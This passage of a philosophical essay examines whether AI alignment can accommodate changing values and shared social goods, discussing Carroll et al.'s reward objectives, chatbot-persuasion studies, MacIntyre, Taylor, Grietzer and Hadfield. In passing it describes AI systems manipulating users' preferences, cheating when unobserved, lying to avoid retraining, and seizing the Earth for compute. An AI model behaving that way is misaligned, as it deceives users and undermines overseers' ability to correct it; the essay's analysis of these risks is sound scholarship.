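| Final reward | Her values at the end | Streaming twice | Her earlier objections to the change count for nothing |
| Initial reward | Her values at the start | Choir twice | It can lock her in, or make her later self miserable |
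| Natural shifts reward | The values she would have had without the machine | Choir twice | It gives up on helping her values improve beyond that course, and can still lead to bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | Her values at each moment, with any plan that alters their natural course ruled out | Choir twice | Often little is left except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Her values now, counting only the next step | Choir twice | The machine is less capable, and some bad influence pays off at once |
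| Privileged reward | One set of values that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Someone must choose the set, and pursuing it can still push her away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set of values she could reach, each of which must rate the plan at least as good as doing nothing | Choir twice | Often only doing nothing passes |

The name ParetoUD combines "unambiguous desirability", the test in the table, with Pareto efficiency, which chooses among the plans that pass.

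Existing systems resemble some of these objectives. A recommender system that learns from clicks optimizes something like real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. RLHF resembles final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Fitting a reward model once and then training against it for a long time is closer to initial reward. Carroll and colleagues admit that these matches depend on simplifications.

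Serving initial reward can trap a person in a life he hates, even though a machine that ignores later values should have no reason to change them. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A machine that serves his initial values will push him into poetry and keep him there, although he is unhappy every day.

Shortening the machine's planning horizon doesn't reliably help either. It removes slow campaigns of persuasion, but clickbait works immediately, and a recommender that plans only one step ahead won't account for losing the user's trust.

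Three of the objectives also depend heavily on what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose the singer, left alone, would have streamed in both periods. ParetoUD then permits only streaming twice, since any choir evening would look worse to her later self. The constrained objective also requires the assistant to let streaming change her. Natural shifts reward gives the strangest result, one choir evening followed by streaming, for a score of 3 + 5 = 8. The assistant gives her streaming in the second period because she would have wanted it by then if she had streamed in the first, but she went to the choir instead and doesn't want it.

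Modelling changing values doesn't require new mathematics, because a designer can treat θ as part of the state of the world and write a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues prove that, for any rule that scores whole histories, there is an ordinary problem with a fixed reward function that has the same best plans. But the designer has to choose the rule first. So communitarians would be wrong to say that the mathematics can't represent changing values, though designers can't use it to decide which values to serve.

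In one example, an AI can show a man conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 beforehand, but it turns him into a believer who rates seeing more of them at 100. Over three or more steps, real-time reward favors converting him. In another, an AI trainer can nudge a tired woman off her couch. She rates the nudge at −100, but once she is energized she rates nudges at 100. The two examples have the same mathematical structure, yet most people would want the man left alone, and many would be glad of the trainer. The reward functions therefore leave out whatever justifies treating the two cases differently.

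### Do AI systems change what people value?

The singer's numbers are invented, and a designer could reasonably ask whether real assistants have any such effect. The best evidence concerns systems told to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a nine-point scale. They then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and had neutral conversations about four others. The chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if the rating was below 5.

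Forty-seven people came back two weeks later. When the chatbot had argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98 after the chat and was 6.81 at the follow-up. The chatbot argued for strictness with only 26 of them, whose average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the chat and was 4.67 at the follow-up. Ratings did not change significantly after neutral conversations. The paper reports a difference between persuasive and neutral chats of 0.18 standard deviations at first and 0.41 after two weeks, although the first figure looks too low for the averages and spreads printed beside it.

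These results call for caution. The chatbot always pushed people toward the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way anyway when people answer twice. Teng and colleagues report that further checks rule out this explanation. They also describe the effect as growing over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those right after the chat. Participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing, and the researchers infer from this that participants were unaware of the influence, which is rather indirect evidence.

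The case of an assistant that nobody has told to persuade is closer to the singer's. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied 200 American adults who wrote advice for people facing real dilemmas. Some first talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had been told to support the person's reasoning without recommending anything or advocating any values. The others read a fixed text of considerations generated by the same models. Everyone then filled in a standard values questionnaire.

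Compared with the readers, people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal values, such as achievement and independence, relative to social ones, such as tradition and care for others. The shift was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, depending on the model. This lends some support to the communitarian objection. But the shift had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without AI, and Rahman and colleagues found no sign that people's values or advice became more alike. Nobody knows whether a year of daily conversations would have a lasting effect.

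Writing assistants may have a similar influence. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 participants, in which people who wrote with biased autocomplete moved toward the AI's position in a survey afterwards. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) compared 118 Indian and American writers and found that the suggestions led the Indians to write in a more Western style. This is a change in cultural expression, though, and a person can adopt American phrasing without changing what they care about.

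So the strong claim about origin describes a real effect, but so far a modest one. These studies show AI systems changing people's opinions, emphasis and style. None shows a system forming someone's values from scratch, which would have to happen for the AI to have no independent target.

### Would she approve if she knew more?

Russell accepts that preferences can change, and he warned in *Human Compatible* that a machine aiming to satisfy people's future preferences has a reason to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Simply banning influence would not solve this problem because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, most deployed systems will affect their users' preferences whether or not anyone intends it. Influence may be the whole purpose of an AI teacher or therapist.

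A more ambitious reply is that AI should serve the preferences a person would have under better conditions. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed that AI should follow what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. If the singer and her later, streaming self would reach the same conclusion after enough information and reflection, the assistant would again have a target that did not depend on how much it had influenced her.

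But there's little reason to be confident that they would agree. The singer would need to know, among other things, what a life of choral singing is like for someone who cares about it, and she might have to become such a person to find out. If the two selves start from different concerns, they may also weigh the same facts differently. Carroll and colleagues add that, in practice, nobody can put a person into this ideal state and ask her, so designers would have to estimate her answer from the biased and changeable feedback she gives now.

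*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) makes more modest demands. Among other constraints, it would require that a machine not create too much conflict between a person's urges, goals, commitments and values, and that the person, looking back at the end, endorse what happened. It expresses both as penalties that must stay below a limit. Neither would protect the singer. After two periods of streaming, she rates what happened at 10 and every alternative lower, so she endorses it completely. She may well be free of inner conflict too, and so may one of Sen's contented widows. Kanwal and Tran also want limits on manipulation and distorted beliefs, and protection for the singer and the widow would have to come mostly from these.

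### Can "legitimate" be defined without a community?

That brings the problem back to how values change. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement is easy to forget. An assistant would also fail the singer if it kept booking her into rehearsals indefinitely because she wanted them in the first week.

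*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, offers one possible definition in its rubric for identifying conversations in which an AI distorts someone's value judgments. The rubric excludes genuine moral learning, in which a user reflects on the AI's perspective, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the new view authentically represents her values, even if she has changed her position. This gets many cases right, but a successful manipulator would also make the user feel that her new view was authentic.

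A stricter test is whether the person directed the change herself and could have slowed, stopped or reversed it. Someone who takes up jazz because she suspects she is missing something passes this test, but a cult member doesn't. The test works less well for milder influence. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), people writing with an opinionated assistant accepted only ideas they agreed with. In that sense they stayed in charge, but the assistant had chosen which ideas they saw. The test also works badly for children. They can't direct their own upbringing, but their parents can still influence them legitimately.

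Liberals can offer a standard that covers both, on which influence is legitimate if it doesn't rely on deception or coercion and leaves the person at least as able as before to examine and revise what she values. This is close to what Kymlicka thought liberals should protect, and it explains why a good school differs from a cult even though both change people deeply. By this standard, the singer's assistant was wrong to decline rehearsals without telling her, whether or not she later came to love streaming.

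Communitarians will reply that the standard has no content until someone specifies which kinds of influence are acceptable. When one choir member tells another "we missed you on Thursday", she is applying pressure, but most choirs would consider it ordinary friendliness. If an app sends the same words every Thursday because they bring people back, it looks like manipulation. An aunt's lecture about marriage might be welcome advice in one family and an intrusion in another. People learn these distinctions from others, and a machine that lacked them could not tell pressure from care. The communitarians seem to be right about this.

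It doesn't follow that the community's opinion settles which influence is legitimate. The women Nussbaum describes lived among people who thought their situation was normal, and the program that changed their minds came from outside. If local standards determined legitimacy, the program's influence would have been illegitimate. A definition of legitimate influence that includes the program has to rely on something the women could use against local opinion, such as their ability to compare their lives with others and complain. That is still a moral standard that people have to learn somewhere, but it doesn't belong to the community they use it to judge.

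By this standard, the singer's assistant should tell her that it has been declining rehearsals, ask before making a habit of this, and warn her before she loses her place among the altos. It needs to know the choir's customs to judge when to warn her. If she considers the warning and still prefers to stream, the assistant should let her.

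## Can goods that exist only in shared practices be written into a reward function?

A singer who leaves her choir for a streaming service can hear more Brahms than before, and hear it sung better. Communitarians who defend shared goods would say she has still lost something, because part of what was good about the choir existed only in forty people singing together. A reward function that adds up what each person receives might leave out that good.

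### The child who plays chess for candy

MacIntyre's version of this claim depends on his concept of a practice, which he defines as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with internal goods. People achieve these goods by trying to meet the activity's own standards of excellence, and in trying, they also extend their abilities and their idea of what the activity is for. The goods are internal because people can get them only by taking part in that practice or one very like it. Chess and farming are practices, but tic-tac-toe and planting turnips are not. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Philosophy of Alasdair MacIntyre* notes that he left the boundary vague.

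MacIntyre's best-known example is a child who has no interest in chess but badly wants candy. An adult offers her 50 cents' worth of candy a week to play, and another 50 cents' worth if she wins. He plays so that winning is difficult but possible. As long as candy is her only reason to play, she has every reason to cheat if she can get away with it. MacIntyre hopes that she will come to value what chess itself offers, such as analytical skill and strategic imagination, and that cheating would then defeat only herself.

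Candy, like money and fame, is an external good, which people can get in many other ways. External goods become somebody's property, and often the more one person has, the less there is for others. People compete for internal goods too, but when a player finds a beautiful new defense, everyone who plays chess is better off. Internal goods can also include a way of living. *Missing the point?* (2026), a post on a University of Edinburgh blog, says that in MacIntyre's example of portrait painting they include both excellent portraits and the life of a painter.

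Suppose the child would win one honest game in five. Honest play then earns her 60 cents' worth of candy a week on average, and successful cheating earns her 100. If she gets nothing when the adult catches her, cheating still earns her more on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 40%. The adult can watch her more closely, which is roughly what AI developers do when a system finds ways to score well without doing the task. But if a fair game becomes worth more than 40 cents to her in itself, she will play fair even when nobody is watching.

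A designer can write that extra value into a reward function as a bonus for fair, well-played games, but it is hard to define a well-played game. MacIntyre holds that people without experience of a practice aren't competent to judge its internal goods. For example, a designer who doesn't play chess might reward daring sacrifices and get a machine that sacrifices its queen needlessly.

### Taylor's dam and hero

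Taylor's essay "Irreducibly Social Goods", in *Philosophical Arguments* (1995), criticizes welfare economics. Helfer and Camati (2019), in *Bens irredutivelmente sociais como pressuposto para a defesa de direitos coletivos*, list three assumptions that Taylor finds in the field: the value of an action lies in its consequences, consequences count insofar as they satisfy people, and satisfaction belongs to individuals. The last, atomist assumption seems obvious because only individuals have thoughts and feelings, and the alternative seems to require a group mind.

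Taylor begins his reply by considering what makes a thought possible. A Neolithic village could not have built a pyramid, because it didn't have enough slaves. It also could not have called anyone sophisticated, but for a different kind of reason. Its language lacked the contrasts that give the word its meaning. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure distinguished *langue*, the code of a language, from *parole*, the particular things people say. Each utterance depends on the code, and the code survives and changes only because people keep speaking. Although each utterance has an individual speaker, the code is the shared practice of a community. Taylor thinks the same is true of roles, offices and laws, and that we can accept this without believing in a group mind.

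Taylor then contrasts heroism with a dam, which is good because it keeps each household dry. If every household could stay dry by other means, nobody would need the dam. People in any society might run into burning houses, but they can admire this as heroism, or aspire to it, only if their culture distinguishes heroism from recklessness. Taylor concludes that anyone who thinks heroism is good must also value the culture that makes it possible.

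An economist might answer that society produces these goods but individuals enjoy them, so a culture is valuable only as a means, like the dam. Taylor replies that the culture is part of the good rather than a cause of it. People can describe a dry house without mentioning the dam, so they can sensibly ask whether something cheaper would keep it dry. They can't sensibly ask for a substitute in the case of heroism, because it can't be described without the shared understanding that makes an act heroic. Rothfork's course notes, *Charles Taylor, Philosophical Arguments*, quote Taylor's conclusion that such cultures are worth fostering "not as contingent instruments, but for themselves".

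Taylor also describes a more intimate kind of shared good, such as friendship. Two people who are fond of each other are friends only if both understand that they are friends and both value the friendship. It is therefore good for "us", and not just for me and for you. In his view, neither friend could have this good unless the other shared it, though he can grant that each enjoys it as an individual.

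The argument about friendship is stronger than the one about culture. Something can be an essential part of a good without being good itself. Nobody can forgive without having been wronged, yet the value of forgiveness gives no one a reason to value wrongs. Taylor could answer that the wrong is only the occasion for forgiveness, while a culture supplies what is admirable about its goods. That seems fair, but it leaves open how much of a culture is worth keeping for the sake of those goods. Helfer and Camati accept that Taylor has refuted atomism, but complain that he gives no criterion for deciding which shared goods deserve protection.

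### What Harsanyi's theorem leaves out

Russell's machine, which adds up people's utilities, has a famous theorem behind it. In 1955, Harsanyi proved that under certain assumptions the value of a prospect for a group must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

U = Σ wᵢUᵢ

Here Uᵢ is the utility of person i, and wᵢ is the weight that this person receives. The assumptions are:

- Each person's preferences between gambles obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.
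- The preferences of whoever decides for the group, for example a machine, obey them too.
- If every member is indifferent between two prospects, the decider is indifferent as well. Economists call this Pareto indifference.

A stronger version of Pareto indifference, which also requires the decider to side with anyone whose preference nobody opposes, ensures that the weights can all be positive. The theorem doesn't determine how large they should be.

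A coin toss shows why the result is a sum. If the toss gives either a utility of 1 to the singer and 0 to her brother, or the reverse, each has an expected utility of 0.5, so both are indifferent between the toss and a compromise that gives each of them 0.5 for certain. By Pareto indifference, the machine must be indifferent too. It values the toss at the average of the two outcomes, so it must value the compromise at that average, with nothing extra for equality. Applying the same reasoning to other gambles leaves only a weighted sum.

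The theorem does not require people to produce or enjoy their goods separately. Suppose two singers each get 3 from singing a duet, 0 from coming alone and 1 from staying home. With equal weights, the total is 6 if both come, 1 if only one does and 2 if neither does. One singer's attendance therefore adds 5 to the total if the other comes and subtracts 1 if the other stays home. Neither singer's attendance adds a fixed amount of good, but the sum still ranks the outcomes sensibly.

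Taylor's argument contradicts Pareto indifference. Helfer and Camati discuss Quebec, which requires children of French speakers who attend public school to do so in French, so that the language survives. Suppose French survives there in one future, everyone gradually switches to English in another, and each person is equally satisfied in both. By that principle, Harsanyi's decider must be indifferent between the two futures. On Taylor's view, the first contains a good that the second lacks, the French language and the ways of life it makes possible, even though no individual's utility is lower in the second.

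Harsanyi's defenders have a good answer to Taylor in most real cases. If people alive today want French to outlive them, their utilities can already include that wish, so they are not indifferent. Taylor's objection matters only where nobody, at any time, would prefer the other future. He could still say that people who never spoke French don't know what they are missing, but it is hard to defend the claim that something valuable has disappeared when nobody has any reason of their own to regret it. The argument about friendship does not support this claim, because a friendship that neither friend values is already over.

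### Promoting mathematics mathematically

Peli Grietzer's *After Orthogonality* (The Gradient, 2026) applies MacIntyre's idea of a practice to AI. Grietzer argues that rational people don't have goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't have them either. He uses "goal" to mean an outcome that an agent values separately from the means of reaching it.

Grietzer starts from a puzzle about human flourishing, which consists partly of rational activities such as proving theorems and talking openly with a friend. If these activities are good only for their results, it is hard to identify the final good they produce, since theorems mostly lead to more theorems. But if their value doesn't depend on results, they look like rituals, yet mathematicians care whether their work advances the subject. Grietzer proposes that a rational action is an excellent contribution to an open-ended practice, and belongs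 to it roughly as a note belongs to a melody. He summarizes this as "promote x x-ingly". A mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and someone who cares about kindness promotes it kindly.

Grietzer takes his main example from an essay by the mathematician Terence Tao on what makes mathematics good. Tao lists qualities such as elegance, rigor and clear exposition, and observes that work which is good in one way tends to lead to work that is good in the others. The best work, in Tao's view, belongs to a larger story and helps to continue it. For Grietzer, the tendency of good work to lead to more good work is part of what mathematical excellence is. He thinks a practice can have such a standard only if doing excellent work now is roughly the best way, within the practice, to bring about excellent work later.

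That condition holds only in ordinary circumstances. Suppose a billionaire promised to donate $100 billion to mathematics if Jacob Lurie, a distinguished mathematician, did some long division by hand. As Grietzer admits, the most useful thing Lurie could then do for mathematics would be the long division, which is not excellent mathematics.

Grietzer contrasts people who reason in this way with an agent that compares outcomes and takes whatever action leads to the best one. He thinks a "type mismatch" between the two makes it nearly impossible to translate human interests into something such an agent could maximize. Part of his argument is that scientists usually try to spread their beliefs by publishing research for others to judge. If each instead promoted her own theory through bribery, fraud and slander, science would lose its means of correcting scientists' errors. The requirement to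 act well by the standards of science therefore limits how any one scientist can shape its future.

He also argues that a quantity such as total philosophical excellence means little outside philosophy. If Aristotle's achievements are the greatest in philosophy, should a machine fill the universe with copies of ancient Greece? A philosopher trying to write a good paper never has to answer such questions. But a government that divides money between philosophy departments and orchestras has to compare practices from the outside, however roughly. The argument about error is more persuasive, because any agent may be wrong about what is good for science.

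### Scoring the whole history

The strongest reply to Grietzer is that a reward function can score an entire history, including who did what and how. A designer could give a chess game its full value only if nobody cheated, or give a scientific discovery less value if its author bribed the referees. Such a function can represent any rule of conduct by giving 1 to every history in which the agent follows the rule and 0 to every other history. Grietzer concedes in his notes that the choices he describes can be written as utility maximization, though he says the utility function would look unnatural.

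Rewards that depend only on the current state and action are more limited. Suppose a choir may sing a Latin mass with Italian or German pronunciation, so long as it doesn't switch halfway. Each half of the mass earns a reward that depends only on how the choir pronounces that half. The two consistent performances (all Italian and all German) then earn the same combined total as the two mixed ones (Italian then German, and German then Italian), because both pairs contain the same four rewards. So the two consistent performances cannot both score higher than the two mixed ones.

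Abel and colleagues proved the general result in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered three types of task, which specify acceptable ways of behaving, rank ways of behaving, or rank sequences of events. For each type, they showed that some tasks cannot be expressed by a reward that depends only on the present situation. They also gave efficient algorithms that either find a suitable reward function for a finite environment or establish that none exists.

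The usual remedy is to give the machine a memory. If the state records how the choir sang the first half, the designer can reward the second half for matching it. Reward machines, which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced in 2018, do this with a small automaton that tracks what has happened and sets the reward accordingly. The result by Carroll and colleagues, that an ordinary reward function can reproduce the best plans under any rule for scoring histories, also covers these cases. But a machine can't store everything, since even 30 yes-or-no events can produce about a billion different histories. The designer has to decide which parts of the past matter, which requires knowing the practice.

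Grietzer even proposes a decision rule for qualities such as honesty and kindness that is itself a kind of utility function. If x(a) is how honest an action is, and X is the agent's total future honesty, the rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

V(a) = f(x(a)) + g(E[X | a])

Both functions have upper limits, and g's is lower. Suppose f runs from 0 to 10 and g from 0 to 4. A perfectly candid answer might score 10 + 1 = 11, and a slightly less candid one that does much more for the AI's future honesty might score 8 + 4 = 12. A lie that would stop developers from retraining the AI to be less honest scores at most 1 + 4 = 5, however much honesty it would protect.

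This rule works because it scores each action separately, at the moment of choice. An ordinary reinforcement learner that maximized the sum of f over its lifetime could choose to lie. It would lose 9 points today, but if avoiding retraining gained it 2 points on each of 100 later answers, it would end up 191 points ahead. So Grietzer has identified a real difference between ways of pursuing honesty, and a designer who simply rewards honest behavior could get the wrong one. But this difference doesn't show that the right one can't be expressed mathematically.

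### Would a practice keep a machine within bounds?

Grietzer hopes that an AI devoted to doing mathematics mathematically would influence the world only through its mathematical work. But he acknowledges that it isn't clear which actions belong to mathematics. A mathematician working on a proof also picks up a pen, takes the bus to her office and perhaps buys amphetamines. An AI might open a programming tool, search the web for papers, or take over the Earth for computing power. He thinks mathematics has natural boundaries that exclude such a takeover, but he calls the question complex.

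Practices also depend on work outside them, such as raising money and building offices for mathematicians. Grietzer calls these activities support practices, and thinks they have standards of their own, as couples' therapy does. But a therapist AI that cared only about one marriage on Mars might strip the Earth for computing power to become a better therapist. To prevent this, Grietzer relies on virtues such as kindness, honesty and respect, which apply to every activity.

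Much depends on those virtues, because a practice isn't necessarily good. A blood feud can have standards of courage and honor, and each killing leads to more, so people can promote feuding feudingly. MacIntyre allowed that some practices may simply be evil. Grietzer's virtues would rule out the feud, but people who agree on the word "kindness" often disagree about what is kind. It is also an empirical question whether a machine trained to be kind would stay kind when ruthless competitors were winning.

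A reader commenting on Grietzer's essay on Substack objects that practices that suit humans may not suit machines. If a machine's nature is to optimize, the formula becomes "optimize optimization optimally", which is empty. If machines have some other kind of excellence, Grietzer needs to explain what it is and why it would agree with human virtues. The commenter adds that training machines to have human virtues imposes an outside standard on them, which Grietzer warns against in the case of science.

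The first part of this objection seems right. Grietzer argues that "promote x x-ingly" is a stable pattern for any agent that learns from its successes, because acting well then reinforces itself. In an appendix, he sketches a test of the idea but reports no experiments. A language model would rate how kind or honest each action is, training would reward high ratings, and experts would check whether the resulting AI was a better judge than the one before. The complaint about outside standards is weaker, because teachers impose the standards of chess on every beginner, and developers will have to train their machines toward some standard.

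### Judging a practice from outside

Even if a reward function can represent the goods of a practice, someone has to find out what they are. MacIntyre's claim that outsiders can't judge these goods would disqualify a machine that has only observed the practice. It would also disqualify the many music critics who can't sing, so the claim is too strong unless years of careful listening count as taking part.

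Chess provides some evidence that a reward function can produce such goods without specifying them. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned the game by playing against itself, using only the rules and the results. Its reward had no term for strategic imagination, yet strong players have studied its games for ideas. This worked because the result of a chess game is a good test of the play, provided that nobody can cheat. A choir has no comparable result, and a machine that tried to learn what makes a rehearsal good from attendance or applause would be relying on external goods.

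For choirs, a machine could learn instead from what singers say about rehearsals. Language models have been trained on a great deal of such talk, which might make them fairly good critics. But practitioners keep revising their standards. Tao writes that what counts as good mathematics in a field depends on the state of the field, and that mathematicians should continually debate it. A reward model fitted to their judgments in one year could be out of date a few years later, and if it were also used to decide which papers got published, it might prevent the field from changing. The machine would have to keep learning from practitioners, who would need to stay free to disagree with its earlier ratings.

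### Singing for her

A machine that knew exactly what was good about choral singing might still be unable to give that good to anyone. In the assistance game, it didn't matter who made the paperclips and staples. If the robot sang an alto's part for her, the concert might sound better, but she wouldn't get to sing, which is what she came to do.

Tasioulas's *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics* (2022) makes this a general objection to Russell. He argues that well-being lies in successfully engaging in valuable pursuits, while theories based on pleasure or satisfied preferences equate it with an end state that a person could reach passively, for example if a government put a happiness drug in the water supply. For the same reason, he doubts that a basic income could make up for the loss of fulfilling work, unless people found other activities to replace it.

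The objection is sound against a reward function based on pleasure, but less so against one based on preferences. Someone who wants to climb a mountain herself doesn't get what she wants if a helicopter takes her to the top. The assistance game can represent this preference because its reward depends separately on what the person does and what the machine does. A designer could assign a reward of 3 to an evening when a singer sings her part, and 1 to an evening when she listens while the machine sings it.

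Tasioulas's point still limits what the machine can do. A more capable robot can make more staples, but it can't do her singing for her. If it nags her until she attends 90% of rehearsals instead of 50%, the expected value from her singing rises from 1.5 to 2.7, so a machine that maximizes this number will nag her. The designer could count only the evenings when she comes willingly, but then the machine could raise its reward by making her more willing. At some point, trying to get her to sing more does less for her singing than leaving her alone.

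An AI can still help a choir member by playing the other parts while she practices at home, explaining a difficult passage, or finding the choir a cheaper hall. It could also sing through a loudspeaker at a concert when half the altos are ill. Some choirs would be grateful for that, while others would rather cancel.

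## Would aligning AI with social roles and norms answer the objection?

Several groups of researchers want to align AI with standards, norms or values, and to treat people's preferences only as evidence of what these are. People can hold a machine to such standards even when the standards don't match their own tastes. For example, a choir that uses a machine to fill in for sick altos might expect it to sing quietly enough for the remaining altos to hear one another, and to drop out when the others recover. A singer may think that a stand-in ought to be quiet even if she finds a quiet machine dull.

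### What makes an assistant good

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that an AI should meet standards that fit its social role and that the people it affects have agreed on. For a self-driving car, these include the rules of the road. For a general-purpose assistant, they propose the ideal of a good assistant and suggest what it might involve. A good assistant remembers that it may be wrong about what a user wants, and doesn't assume that she wants the same things at work and at home. When she has to choose between options that are hard to compare, such as two careers, it helps her understand them without pretending to know which is better. It sometimes puts her values ahead of her latest request, and it lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, so it might try to talk an angry user out of revenge and would refuse to help harm someone.

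An assistant aligned with the norms of its social role still has to learn what each user prefers. In the assistance game, the machine learns these preferences, represented by θ, and then satisfies them as fully as it can. The standard for good assistance determines how a role-aligned assistant uses that knowledge.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF already works roughly like this, although developers describe it as learning preferences. Raters usually answer questions such as which reply follows the instructions better or is less harmful. A rater may enjoy the funnier reply more and still mark the accurate one as better. On this account, raters' comparisons are data about a standard, which is the real target of alignment.

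This seems right about InstructGPT, whose contractors had to judge what the user intended. It is less convincing for a thumbs-up a user gives during a chat, which may only mean that she liked the answer. Also, if raters apply a standard given in their instructions, the developer has chosen that standard, and nobody has yet negotiated it with the people affected.

Treating comparisons as judgments does matter in practice, because judgments can be mistaken in a way that tastes can't. If 70% of raters fail to notice that a joke repeats an antisemitic trope, a reward model fitted to their answers will favor the joke. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest recruiting raters from the groups that a harm affects most, partly because those raters are likely to know more about it. In other cases, they would consider giving some people a veto, such as writers whose copyrighted stories a model might reproduce,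 even if most users would enjoy the result.

Roles also restore the shared sense of purpose that MacIntyre thought modern morality had lost, since people build an assistant for a purpose. But "assistant" is a vague description of a machine that books dinners, drafts condolence letters and tutors children. Nurses have had generations to argue about what good nursing is, but people have had only a few years with such machines. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer their list as suggestions and say that society will have to decide.

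### Filling the gaps in a contract

Hadfield-Menell and the law and economics scholar Gillian Hadfield (2018) compare a reward function to a contract in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*. People who write contracts can't specify what should happen in every situation, so contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete. Designers who write reward functions have the same problem.

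Suppose the choir hires a mover to get a piano into the hall by six. The contract doesn't mention the locked fire door in his way, but he knows not to break it down. If he did, the choir could complain, other customers might avoid him, and a court could decide what the contract had implied. A robot rewarded for delivering the piano by six has only the written terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can connect an incomplete instruction with the customs and institutions around it, as the mover does. This is close to the communitarian claim about meaning, since it implies that an instruction alone doesn't fully specify what the person giving it wants.

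In her 2025 talk *Alignment is social*, Hadfield made three proposals for applying these institutions to AI. The first is to build agents with what she calls normative competence, the ability to find out which norms a group enforces and to follow them. The second is to train models to justify their behavior, rewarding justifications that do well when others debate them. The third is to have juries of ordinary people oversee what models do. According to a summary of the talk, she considers static documents such as constitutions insufficient because AI has to keep up as a society's norms change. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applies the idea to politics, arguing that democracies need AI agents whose choices mirror those of the people who make up a democracy.

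A normatively competent agent relies mainly on other people's reactions. It has to notice when a group disapproves, work out which of its actions caused the disapproval, and behave differently next time. It does this while it is working, so it could in principle learn a norm that did not exist when its developers trained it.

### Learning from silence

This is hard for current language models. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield co-wrote, put a newcomer model into a community of two other models that discussed difficult exam questions. The community had a secret norm, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". If the newcomer followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which helped it answer correctly. If it didn't, they replied only "No response." The researchers used 48 such norms, all arbitrary,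 so that the newcomer couldn't have learned them in training.

A newcomer that could look back at its last ten debates mostly failed to learn the norm, and its accuracy on the exam questions stayed below 30%. Using a stronger model, Claude Sonnet, didn't solve the problem. Newcomers did much better with an added component that looked for a norm and edited their messages to fit it. Wynn and colleagues tried several versions of this component. Some imitated the community's messages directly, some first wrote down a guess at the rule, and one compared messages the community had accepted with ones it had ignored. How well they worked depended heavily on the kind of norm and on which model ran the component.

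The researchers then gave the established members some habits unrelated to the norm. In one case, the norm required a certain symbol, and the members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". The newcomer concluded that every response must contain all four. In general, the better a newcomer followed the real norm, the more useless habits it copied. Newcomers copied somewhat less when they took into account which messages the community ignored, but penalizing unnecessary imitation did not stop the copying. Wynn and colleagues contrast this with children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when they see another explanation for the actions or when copying has a downside.

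The newcomer was in a harder position than most human newcomers. A new singer who sits in the wrong chair can ask why everyone is staring, and someone will probably tell her. The norms were also deliberately purposeless. Hadfield and her co-authors defend this choice because real societies have many arbitrary rules about dress and greetings, and they think enforcing these rules helps keep a social order stable. But a model that learned "brimble" perfectly would not have shown that it could understand the purpose of a norm that has one, such as applauding to thank a performer.

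A more serious problem is that groups also punish people for doing the right thing. An assistant that learned norms only from reactions would learn from both families' reproaches that the obedient wife should keep obeying. Hadfield's other two proposals therefore do more than supplement normative competence. Making a model defend the norm in a debate or before a jury might reveal that the norm has no good defense, depending on who takes part in the debate.

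### How to build a moral graph

Taylor's strong evaluation, in which people judge their desires as worthy or unworthy, has inspired a more direct method. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) follows Taylor in defining values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend may want it to be open and to be quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the second criterion counts as a value, because it reflects something she cherishes.

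Their method has four steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about how an AI should respond in a difficult situation. If she answers with a rule or a slogan, it asks what good thing the rule protects, when she has lived by it, or whom she admires for doing so. It wants to know what she pays attention to when she chooses well.
2. The chatbot turns her answers into a "values card", with a title, a short summary and a list of the things she attends to. Two people who both value honesty can end up with different cards. One may attend to the limits of the evidence, and the other to how a listener could misunderstand her.
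3. A language model picks pairs of cards and writes a short story for each about someone who moves from the first value to the second. Other participants say whether that person has become wiser. "Wiser" means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one or balances it against something else that matters.
4. If a majority agrees, the researchers draw an arrow from the first card to the second, labeled with the context in which it applies, such as advising someone in distress. The cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

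To find the best value for a context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. Arrows point from each card to the cards that participants think are wiser. PageRank models a reader who follows these arrows and occasionally jumps to a random card. The cards where she spends the most time rank highest. Suppose participants think that card A is wiser than card B, and that card D is wiser than card A. One arrow points to A and one to D, so a simple count would rank them equally. With PageRank's usual settings, the reader spends 18% of her time on B, 34% on A and 47% on D. D ranks highest because it improves on A, which itself improves on B.

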